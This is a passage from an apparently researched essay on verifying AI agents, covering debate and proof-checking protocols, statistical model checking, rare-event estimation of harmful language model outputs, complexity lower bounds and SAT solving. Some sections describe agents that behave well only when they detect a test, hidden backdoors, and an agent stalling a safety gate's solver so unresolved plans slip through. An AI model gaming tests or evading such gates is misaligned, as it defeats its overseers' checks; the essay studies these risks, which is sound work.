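| Li and colleagues' protocol | Right about the final subclaim | Alice knows the answers; Bob follows a fixed procedure | Each individual question with a stable argument |

Stability is a reasonable requirement for claims that rest on a large body of evidence, but it suits safety properties badly. A single exception makes "no reachable state is forbidden" false, so an argument that examines the states in ten groups fails if it is wrong about any group. Li and colleagues' method then takes as much work as examining every group. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle such a claim if Alice can write out the whole argument and Bob can read it all, which is impossible when the argument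 is exponentially long.

### When human judgement is a black box

Nayebi criticises the use of these theorems for alignment because IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when the calculation includes questions to a black box, such as a human judge. In the sum-check example, the method breaks down at the last step, which calculates f with a equal to 5, because nobody can ask a person whether an action is acceptable when a switch is in position 5.

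Debate avoids this difficulty because it narrows the dispute to one ordinary question that a person can answer. Nayebi objects that doubly-efficient debate excludes tasks with no argument short enough for people to check, and that it needs correct and unbiased judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their 2023 paper. The protocol allows random disagreement among raters, but a mistake that most raters share would count as the truth.

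In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate also needs two equally able agents, one of which tells the truth. They return to a single prover. Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can work for every calculation that consults a black box, but theirs works when the calculation's result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. For example, if changing the result takes errors in more than 1% of the answers, a prover that reports a false result must have given more than 1% false answers. Checking 500 answers at random finds at least one false answer with probability above 99%. The method also works for black boxes that are polynomials of low degree, which can be queried at values such as 5 as well as 0 and 1. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to extend human judgement.

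The verifier can also save an AI prover's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to ask the prover many questions without letting it remember the earlier ones, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. In the paper's experiment, a program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, even for a calculation that used it 67 million times. The verifier ran faster than the full calculation only when the calculation used the program more than about seven million times. The method's guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. It also covers only calculations that tolerate some wrong answers, so, like stable debate, it has trouble with a requirement that a single exception would break.

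A debate can also do harm while producing the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may still reveal information in the transcript that they should not. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies proofs that would show a result is correct without revealing anything else.

### Who checks the checker

Proof checking is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's assumption that a supervisor must be as capable as the agent it supervises. The sum-check verifier only does a little arithmetic and picks random numbers, yet it can catch false claims from a prover with unlimited computing power.

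Wang and Abdulaziz show how to make such a checker trustworthy. They translate a planning problem into a model with clocks, run a fast model checker on it, and pass the result to a certificate checker. The model checker is complicated and unverified, but the translator and the certificate checker have correctness proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. If a bug makes the model checker wrongly report that no plan exists, the certificate checker will reject its certificate. A more capable agent could replace the model checker without any change to the verified parts.

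People still have to trust Isabelle, the computer it runs on and the description of the planning problem, but none of these has to become more complicated as the agent improves. Debate offers less protection because a person makes the final judgment. No one can prove that this person will judge correctly, and a more capable debater may be better at misleading them.

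## The view that statistical guarantees can replace proof

Engineers can often run an agent even when they can't prove anything about it. In statistical model checking, a verifier simulates a fixed policy many times, counts the runs that reach a forbidden state, and uses that count to bound the probability of failure. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, note that the system only has to be executable, so the method works on black boxes and on systems with infinitely many states. The result is weaker than a proof because it allows some chance of failure and some chance that the bound is wrong. Regulators accept this kind of evidence for new medicines.

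### Counting failures

Suppose we want to know how often a robot in the forty-variable warehouse has an accident within its first hundred steps. Hoeffding's inequality states that the accident rate in k independent runs is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore requires 18,445 runs. A computer that simulates a million steps a second finishes them in two seconds, whereas listing all the states would take 13 days. With sixty variables, the number of runs would stay the same, because the formula does not include the number of states. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the sample size rather than the population size.

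An error of 0.01 is far too large if accidents must be rarer than one in a million. A tighter bound holds when no run fails. A policy that fails with probability p passes all N runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. After N runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

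By this rule, a bound of 0.001 needs about 3,000 clean runs. That is few enough to test an assumption such as "the camera network detects a nearby worker with probability at least 0.999", and a proof about the rest of the warehouse can then use that assumption. A bound of 10⁻⁹ needs about three billion clean runs, which at one second each would take 95 years on one computer or five weeks on a thousand. Yao argues that the tolerance for error shrinks as capability grows. If so, the number of runs must grow in inverse proportion to the tolerance.

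A verifier that only has to choose between two answers can often stop early. Suppose it should accept a policy that fails in at most 1% of runs and reject one that fails in at least 2%, with about a 5% chance of error either way, and that either answer is acceptable between those rates. Legay and Delahaye describe a sequential test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, that rejects the policy if the first five runs all fail and accepts it after about 290 runs without a failure.

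*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found that many statistical model checking tools give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence levels allow. The Wald interval, a common textbook formula, puts the failure rate at exactly zero after 100 runs without a failure, although a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100. The paper recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which always provides at least the stated confidence.

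Developers can also undermine a valid test by repeating it. If twenty versions of an agent are all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Each update to an agent needs new test runs, because the earlier runs came from a different policy.

### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorems

Checking a fixed policy over a short run is PP-complete, yet sampling can estimate its probability of failure in two seconds. The PP-completeness result applies to deciding whether that probability is above or below an exact threshold. Littman and colleagues' proof uses the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. With 100 variables, a single assignment can change the answer while changing the probability by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Sampling would need more than 10⁶⁰ runs to detect that difference. The number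 of runs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the difference to be detected, so each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies it by 100.

Sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so it can't certify that something never happens. An estimate always within a factor of two of the true probability could certify this, because the only number within a factor of two of zero is zero. But such an estimate would also show whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, so producing one is NP-hard in the worst case. The estimates that take little computation limit the absolute error, whereas rare failures require a small relative error.

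Finding an optimal or nearly optimal policy also remains as hard as the theorems show. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking does not apply to systems that combine chance with unresolved choices. If the robot's policy has not been chosen, there is no single failure probability to estimate, and sampling one policy reveals little about the others. The same limitation applies to the people around the robot, since a simulation has to assume how often a worker walks into the aisle.

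### Runs that are too long to simulate

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the system, but the length of each run can. In Littman and colleagues' proof that checking a policy over unbounded runs is PSPACE-complete, the world carries out a deterministic computation, so the probability of failure is either 0 or 1. A single run shows which, but it may take exponentially many steps. One run of the 64-switch counter takes 585 years even at a billion steps a second. Balaji and colleagues point out that writing the number of steps in binary amounts to describing an exponentially large MDP succinctly, since each step can have its own copy of every state.

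If the requirement has no time limit, the simulator also needs a rule for when to stop, because a run without an accident so far may still have one later. Daca and colleagues stop a run once it appears to have entered a group of states that it cannot leave. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If a run has visited each state in a group 500 times without leaving, the chance that it has missed a way out is below 1%. Earlier methods fixed run lengths in advance, and those lengths grew exponentially with the number of states.

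The method works well on many standard benchmarks, where runs soon settle into small groups of states. It wouldn't help with a 64-switch counter that returns to its first state after its last, because the group would contain all 2⁶⁴ states. It also needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If a transition out of the group might have a probability of 10⁻⁹, reaching the same confidence takes about five billion visits to each state.

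Designers can avoid very long runs by resetting the whole system, including the agent's memory, to its starting state every hundred steps. Each period between resets then resembles a test run.

### Making rare failures common

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating an altered system that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration.

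Suppose an accident happens only if a gate sensor fails three times in a row, each time with probability 0.001. The probability of an accident is then 10⁻⁹. A verifier simulates a sensor that fails half the time, so one run in eight ends in an accident. The verifier weights each accident by (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, because three failures in a row are that much less likely with the real sensor. The expected average over all runs is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, which is the true probability. With a thousand runs, the standard error is about 8% of that value.

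This works because the verifier knew how the accident would happen. Suppose a worker can also cause an accident by climbing over the gate, with probability 10⁻⁸. If the altered simulation doesn't make this more common, a thousand runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will still be close to 10⁻⁹, about eleven times too low, and the verifier won't be able to tell from the results.

Splitting leaves the system unchanged and concentrates on the runs that come closest to failure. Suppose one run in ten brings the robot within nine metres of a worker, one in ten of those brings it within eight metres, and so on down to one metre, which counts as an accident. The verifier starts 10,000 runs, keeps those that come within nine metres, copies them until it has 10,000 again, and continues each copy with fresh random numbers. It repeats this for each shorter distance, then multiplies the nine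 proportions to estimate an accident probability of about 10⁻⁹. In the ideal case, these 90,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 9% of the estimate.

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by copying simulation runs that come close to failing, so it needs some measure of progress towards failure. A policy that does harm only on one secret input produces no near misses to copy. Estimating the probability of failure to within a factor of two is NP-hard, so no rare-event method is likely to be both fast and accurate on every system.

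### Rare failures of language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

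Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity, sampled from the unsafe version, and reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴.

Yang and colleagues retrained a copy of the model to fail more often, and tested their method on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word, because its true probability is easy to calculate precisely. For a group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples from the retrained copy of GPT-2 to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Even including the retraining, the method used less than 1/800 of the computation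 that ordinary sampling did.

The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three particular words had to appear in any order, the method saved computation only for the rarest combination, by a factor of 11. Harm by an agent may take many steps and many forms, so these harder cases are probably more representative of such harm. Yang and colleagues also warn that their reliability check can look good even when the samples have missed an entire way for the event to happen.

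Splitting has had mixed results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. They prove that the estimate is correct on average whichever answers they copy, but a poor choice makes it less precise. On one task where the probability of harm was about 10⁻⁵, their best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that judged partial answers only by how harmful they already were was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling.

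In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of small models. They note that methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure often find none and estimate its probability as zero. This error is dangerous in safety work because it suggests that the failure can't happen.

Another approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer and studied how the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not guarantees, because the trend may not continue.

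### When deployment differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Every statistical guarantee needs some assumption of this kind. A proof also depends on its world model, but it covers even states that are very unlikely under that model.

Moderate differences between testing and deployment are manageable if someone can bound them. Suppose three million test runs without a failure limit the failure rate to one in a million. If no situation is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most one in 10,000. If some situations could never have come up in the tests, the tests set no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Even small differences can matter. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by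 several orders of magnitude.

Attackers also look for unusual situations. Suppose ordinary requests cause a failure once in a billion and attackers' requests once in a thousand. If one request in every 10,000 comes from an attacker, failures become about 100 times as common. The method in *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the rate of violations for an assumed share of hostile users, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

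Developers can draw their tests from real use, for example by releasing an agent to a small group first. Jones and colleagues note that this only partly solves the problem, because use changes over time. The guarantee also depends on recognising failures. If an automated judge detects only half of them, a test with no detected failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate that is twice as high.

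### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. Three billion clean test runs would then provide almost no evidence about its behaviour in deployment, and more tests would not help. Neither would rare-event methods if they simulated only test conditions.

Current models can often tell tests from real use, though not reliably, and this sometimes changes how they behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that the effect varies in size and direction between models. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it expects its actions to have no real consequences. Some developers compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations with how often it does so in real use, but the *Beam Model Technical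 Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests help, but a strict guarantee needs extremely realistic ones. One way to tell deployment from tests is to guess "deployment" whenever the agent fails, which works better the more the two failure rates differ. So if no method of guessing yields "deployment" more than one percentage point more often in deployment than in tests, the failure rates differ by at most one percentage point. To extend a bound of 10⁻⁹ to deployment on this basis alone, the margin would have to be about 10⁻⁹ too. Confirming that by experiment would require billions of examples from both settings.

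Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure, without running the agent and so without giving it a test to recognise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. A verifier who knows the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too small to measure by ordinary sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of simple networks without running them. It was often more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage was even greater for rare outputs. But these networks had random weights, and ARC has yet to extend the method to trained ones.

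## Do the lower bounds apply to the cases that arise?

The hardness theorems support the pessimistic view only if they apply to the agents that people need to verify. They might not apply, either because a theorem depends on an unproved assumption or because the inputs that make verification hard rarely occur.

### How firm each lower bound is

The firmest bound is that deciding whether a good enough policy exists in a succinct world is EXPTIME-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every input, even if P = NP. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965.

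The proof constructs a program D that disagrees with every polynomial-time program on some input. D reads the text of a program M, runs M on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite of M's answer. Suppose a polynomial-time program F gave the same answers as D. We could pad F's text with blank lines until 2ⁿ exceeded F's running time. D would then run F on F's text to the end and give the opposite answer, so F can't exist, although D itself runs in exponential time. F. C. Hennie and Stearns later sharpened the theorem, and Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) describes their version as still the tightest known.

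EXPTIME-hard problems inherit this bound because a fast translation turns any input of D into an instance of the problem. If the translation turns n symbols into at most n³, the hardest MDPs with descriptions of N symbols take roughly 2 to the power of ∛N steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for a million symbols. But the theorem describes only long-run growth, so it doesn't rule out a program that is fast on every description below some fixed size.

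The other bounds depend on separations that nobody has proved. The table lists the bounds from most to least firm, since P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PP, which would imply P ≠ PSPACE.

| Question about a succinct world | Hard for | Rules out polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Does a good enough policy exist for an unbounded run? | EXPTIME | Unconditionally |
| Can a fixed policy ever reach a forbidden state? | PSPACE | If P ≠ PSPACE |
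| Is a fixed policy's chance of harm over a short run below a threshold? | PP | If P ≠ PP |
| Does a fixed policy avoid all harm over a short run? | coNP | If P ≠ NP |

The best recent progress towards separating P from PSPACE concerns how much memory a computation needs. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, proved that a machine can reproduce any t-step computation with memory proportional to √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, that is about 6 million cells, compared with 25 billion for the previous method. Lowering the exponent from one half to arbitrarily close to zero would prove that P does not equal PSPACE, because every problem in P would then need less memory than some problems in PSPACE do. In August 2026, *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, described such separations as far beyond current techniques.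 The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an exponent of two fifths for single-tape machines, still far from zero.

Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come. In June, Computational Complexity (2026) described a far easier goal, proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, as out of reach. In December, Fortnow still expected never to see a proof of P ≠ NP, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now feels that one "is not far". His view followed OpenAI's proof in November that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4 and no more slowly. He had not expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would make every row of the table unconditional.

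The separation VP ≠ VNP, also from November, concerns counting, as the PP row does. It shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. But ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that nobody knows whether they can compute such counts in polynomial time.

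Even a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time checking. Showing that PSPACE-hard and coNP-hard problems take exponential time requires a stronger assumption, and the standard one has failed.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the worst formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, states that as clauses get longer, the time needed approaches the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment.

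Two AI systems refuted both hypotheses in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing about 14 million tokens (pieces of text) in the process. An internal OpenAI model found a similar result independently, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. Both companies supplied proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

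2 to the power of O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 97% of n for a million variables. It is 66% of n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, and it falls to 2% only when the number of variables has about 300,000 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment whenever there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers use.

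The result also has little bearing on other NP problems. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that translating Subset Sum (whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target) or the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a separate algorithm for Subset Sum that takes 2⁰·⁴⁹ⁿ steps instead of about 2⁰·⁵ⁿ, but this is still exponential.

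The refutation of ETH weakens several claims about how long verification must take. In the warehouse with one light switch per variable, a reachability checker has to solve 3-SAT. Under ETH, its worst-case running time would have been exponential in the number of switches, but that argument no longer holds. ETH would also have supported Gumbau Mezquita's claim that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. Yao tells lay readers that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe because the problem is coNP-complete. Completeness alone never implied this, and an argument from ETH no longer works either.

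As Fortnow notes, a conclusion can still be true after one of the arguments for it fails. The new algorithm helps least with the most important policies. Suppose a policy reads 100 bits and computes its action with 10,000 logic gates. The usual translation into 3-SAT adds a variable for each gate, which gives about 10,100 variables. Even if the exponent in the algorithm's running time were only 2% of that number, it would take about 2²⁰² steps, so trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would be faster. For PSPACE-hard questions, one could also assume directly that predicting a machine with n memory cells takes time exponential in n. The failure of ETH does not refute that assumption, because 3-SAT is only one of the problems that such a machine can solve.

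Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, suggests a replacement in the post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the conjecture that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of nᶜ steps. If this held for c = 1/2, the worst formulas with 10,000 variables would take more than about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be enough for most pessimistic arguments about the computation required.

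ETH was one of three well-known hardness assumptions to fail that month, so the replacement deserves some caution. Gasarch gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than assumptions about exact running times. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, whereas a somewhat faster exponential algorithm would have far narrower consequences. The EXPTIME bounds don't depend on any of these assumptions.

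### Why solvers succeed on large problems

Even a proven lower bound can be a poor guide to how hard a particular system is to verify. In 2002, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer published a proof that any circuit able to decide the truth of every statement of up to 610 symbols in a logic called WS1S needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, more than would fit in the known universe. Yet since the 1990s engineers have used a program called MONA to decide statements in this logic, including some about hardware designs. MONA works because the statements engineers write are not the ones that make the circuit so large.

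SAT solvers are the most important example. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values this forces, and guesses again. When the values contradict each other, the solver traces which guesses caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and returns to an earlier guess.

Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a, or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c". The solver has already chosen values for 30 unrelated variables when it sets a to true. The first two clauses then force b and c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the contradiction to a alone and adds the clause "not a". A simpler search that only backed up one step could reach the same contradiction for every setting of the other 30 variables, about a billion times. The new clause rules out all of these cases at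 once, much as IC3 drops irrelevant details from a dangerous state.

Solvers work best when contradictions have short explanations. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed the backdoor as one measure of such structure. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given values, leave a formula a fast procedure can solve. They found a backdoor of 12 variables in a logistics-planning formula with nearly 7,000. Twelve variables have only 4,096 settings, so the formula is easy to solve once you know which variables to choose. Finding a small backdoor can be hard, but solvers tend to pick useful variables because they favour those involved in recent conflicts.

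Planners benefit from structure in a similar way. Many of them estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions can make conditions true but never false. Under this assumption, finding some plan takes polynomial time if all preconditions are positive, which is one of the easier cases that Bylander identified. Jörg Hoffmann later showed that in many standard planning domains, an ideal version of this estimate has few misleading dead ends, so following it usually leads to the goal.

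Fortnow argues in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches. Tools often solve practical cases of satisfiability, integer programming and the travelling salesman problem, or come close to the best answer. In November 2026 he asked what a fast algorithm for NP problems would still add, apart from breaking codes. According to the same blog, P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work well on every problem people care about. It is also possible that P = NP but the algorithm is too slow to use.

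### Small problems that defeat solvers

Some very small verification problems remain infeasible. Suppose a warehouse has 21 robots and 20 charging bays, each of which holds one robot. The safety property is that the robots never all charge at once, because one must always watch for fires. This obviously holds, since there are more robots than bays. The negation of the property, written as a formula, has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a robot with a bay. It has 21 clauses that require each robot to have a bay and 4,200 that forbid any two robots from sharing one.

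This is the pigeonhole principle, which Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) describes as easy to prove by counting but exponentially hard for weak proof systems. CDCL can only use one such system, resolution, which derives each new clause by combining two earlier ones. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes, so a plain CDCL solver takes exponential time however it chooses its guesses.

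A solver that can add up inequalities finishes almost at once, because the robots occupy at least 21 places in total and the bays provide at most 20. The difficulty therefore comes from the method, not the warehouse. Researchers have strengthened resolution by adding statements about whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. *Prove a superpolynomial lower bound for dag-like resolution over parities* records a result by Efremenko, Garlík and Itsykson that this method, if it obeys a restriction called regularity, still needs exponentially long proofs to refute a pigeonhole formula that writes hole numbers in binary. Nobody has yet proved that any formula requires proofs of more than polynomial length in the unrestricted method.

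Random formulas are hard for a different reason. At about 4.3 clauses per variable, roughly half of large random 3-SAT formulas have a solution, and solvers find little structure to exploit. Some of these formulas with fewer than a thousand variables are too hard for solvers that can handle industrial formulas with millions.

Formulas based on cryptography are also hard. An engineer can write a circuit that multiplies two numbers and ask a solver for inputs greater than 1 that give a particular 2,048-bit product. If the product comes from two large secret primes, finding those inputs means factoring it, which no known solver can do.

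Nobody can reliably predict which formulas will be hard. Size is a poor guide. Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues trained statistical models to predict running times from measurable features of a formula. These models work fairly well on formulas like those in the training data and less well on new kinds. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas whose variables form very clear clusters, with few connections between them, can still need exponentially long resolution proofs. Industrial formulas often have this structure, which had seemed to explain why they are easy.

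In practice, engineers find out whether a solver can handle a problem by running it. If it gives no answer in time, they can supply a missing fact, try a different proof method or simplify the design. The solvers' success therefore comes partly from people adapting their systems to the tools, which makes it weaker evidence about agents that nobody designed with a solver in mind.

### Does a capable agent turn every case into the worst case?

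Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case theorems are a poor guide to ordinary cases. Programmers accept the sorting algorithm quicksort, for example, even though it is slow on rare inputs. Yao replies that capable AI systems are powerful optimisers that look for edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario".

Sorting gives this reply some support, because quicksort's average speed on ordinary inputs doesn't protect it against someone who chooses the input. Quicksort usually sorts a million items with about 25 million comparisons, but on the worst inputs it can need 500 billion. In 1999 Douglas McIlroy published a short program that constructs such inputs for almost any version of quicksort by tracking which comparisons it makes.

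Yao's argument, however, conflates the worst situation that a given agent can face with the worst case in the hardness theorems, which is the agent that is hardest to verify. An optimiser that searches for bad situations does not make the agent harder to verify. If a hostile program controlled when the worker enters and leaves the warehouse aisle, the check of the careful policy would still visit only four states, because it already allows for every movement the worker might make. Hostile inputs are a serious problem for statistical guarantees, but not for a proof that covers every input.

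A better argument for Yao's conclusion is that capable agents solve hard problems as they work. Suppose an agent searches for the cheapest delivery schedule and then carries it out. Predicting its exact behaviour requires predicting the result of the search, which may be as hard as the search itself. A more capable agent searches more deeply, so its behaviour is harder to predict. But a safety proof can often avoid this prediction. If the code that carries out the schedule always checks the lamp before the robot enters the aisle, the robot is safe whichever schedule the search finds. The proof becomes hard when safety depends on the schedule itself, for example when each delivery is harmless but some combination blocks a fire exit.

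Verification does face the worst case when someone builds a system to resist analysis. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model's builder can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. A malicious supplier might do this, and so might an agent that writes the code of its own successor. A sound verifier still would not certify such a model, so the deception succeeds only if people deploy systems that they could not verify.

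A gate that checks an agent's plans one by one can face a similar attack. The agent might submit, accidentally or strategically, a plan that takes the gate's solver far too long to analyse. The plan is blocked if the gate treats a timeout as a refusal, but the agent can bypass the gate if unresolved plans are let through to avoid delays. Developers under commercial pressure may prefer the second setting, which no complexity theorem rules out.

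Training does not aim to make most current AI systems either hard or easy to analyse. Fortnow compares neural networks with the arbitrary programs in Rice's theorem, since people can mostly study either only through inputs and outputs. With a well-designed program, by contrast, the programmers know how it is supposed to work. An engineer who wants a short proof usually starts from that knowledge, which a trained system does not come with.

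### The agent's own limits

The hardness theorems apply to agents as well as verifiers, so even a superintelligent agent can't quickly solve every planning problem in a succinctly described world. If finding a way to cause an accident requires an exponentially long search, the agent can't deliberately plan that accident.

Some critics of AI risk argue that computational complexity will keep AI itself weak. Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that asymptotic bounds leave out constant factors and extra computing power, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects. Because an agent needs only a plan that works, it can also approximate the best one or choose an easier problem that serves the same purpose.

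The agent has an advantage over the verifier because it needs just one harmful path, while the verifier has to exclude them all. Suppose an agent could cause harm in 1,000 separate ways, and a solver can settle each one in time with probability 0.99. If these outcomes are independent, the probability that the solver settles all 1,000 in time is about 0.004%. The agent can ignore the difficult cases and look for an easy one that works.

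The number of harmful paths matters less when a single argument rules them all out, as "the lock is off" does in the system with 64 switches. Designers can also choose a system for which such an argument exists, whereas the agent has to work with the system it is given. Better algorithms don't necessarily give the agent an advantage. If an algorithm always finds an accident when one is possible, then finding none proves the system is safe, so a fast algorithm of this kind would help both sides.

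Verifiers can sometimes use the agent's limits. An agent that will run for a day at a thousand steps a second takes 86.4 million steps. A proof about that many steps is enough, even if a longer run could end in an accident. Cryptography also relies on limits of this kind. Suppose the gate opens only for a secret, random 128-bit code that the robot cannot read. A strict reachability check reports that the gate can open, because some code opens it. But an agent that tried a trillion codes a second for a century would have about a one in 10¹⁷ chance of finding that code. A verifier that accepts a tiny probability of the gate opening can certify it, however intelligent the agent is.

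Locks that check digital signatures are more convenient because they don't have to store a secret. Their security depends on the assumption that forging a signature is hard, which nobody has proved and which would not follow even from P ≠ NP. Aaronson expects AI to discover algorithms that break cryptosystems now in use, and is "virtually certain" that AI laboratories already have unpublished results in that area. A guarantee that relies on what an agent can't compute may therefore fail as agents improve, whereas an inductive invariant holds against any agent that stays within the model.

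## Can the methods handle neural networks?

The most capable agents are large neural networks, but engineers developed most verification methods for circuits, protocols and hand-written programs. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function. In verification research, this function is most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network contains no rule such as "go only if the gate is locked" that a verifier could read.

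A verifier usually considers a single pass through the network and asks whether any input in a given region can produce a forbidden output.

### The complexity of a single pass

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that 3-SAT reduces to this question for ReLU networks. A version of the reduction needs only one hidden layer. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for a variable, with 1 for "true". For the clause "x, or y, or not z", a neuron computes ReLU(z − x − y), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network adds up these values, so the total is zero when every clause is true. Fractional inputs could also make it zero, so the network computes a second total, the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero.

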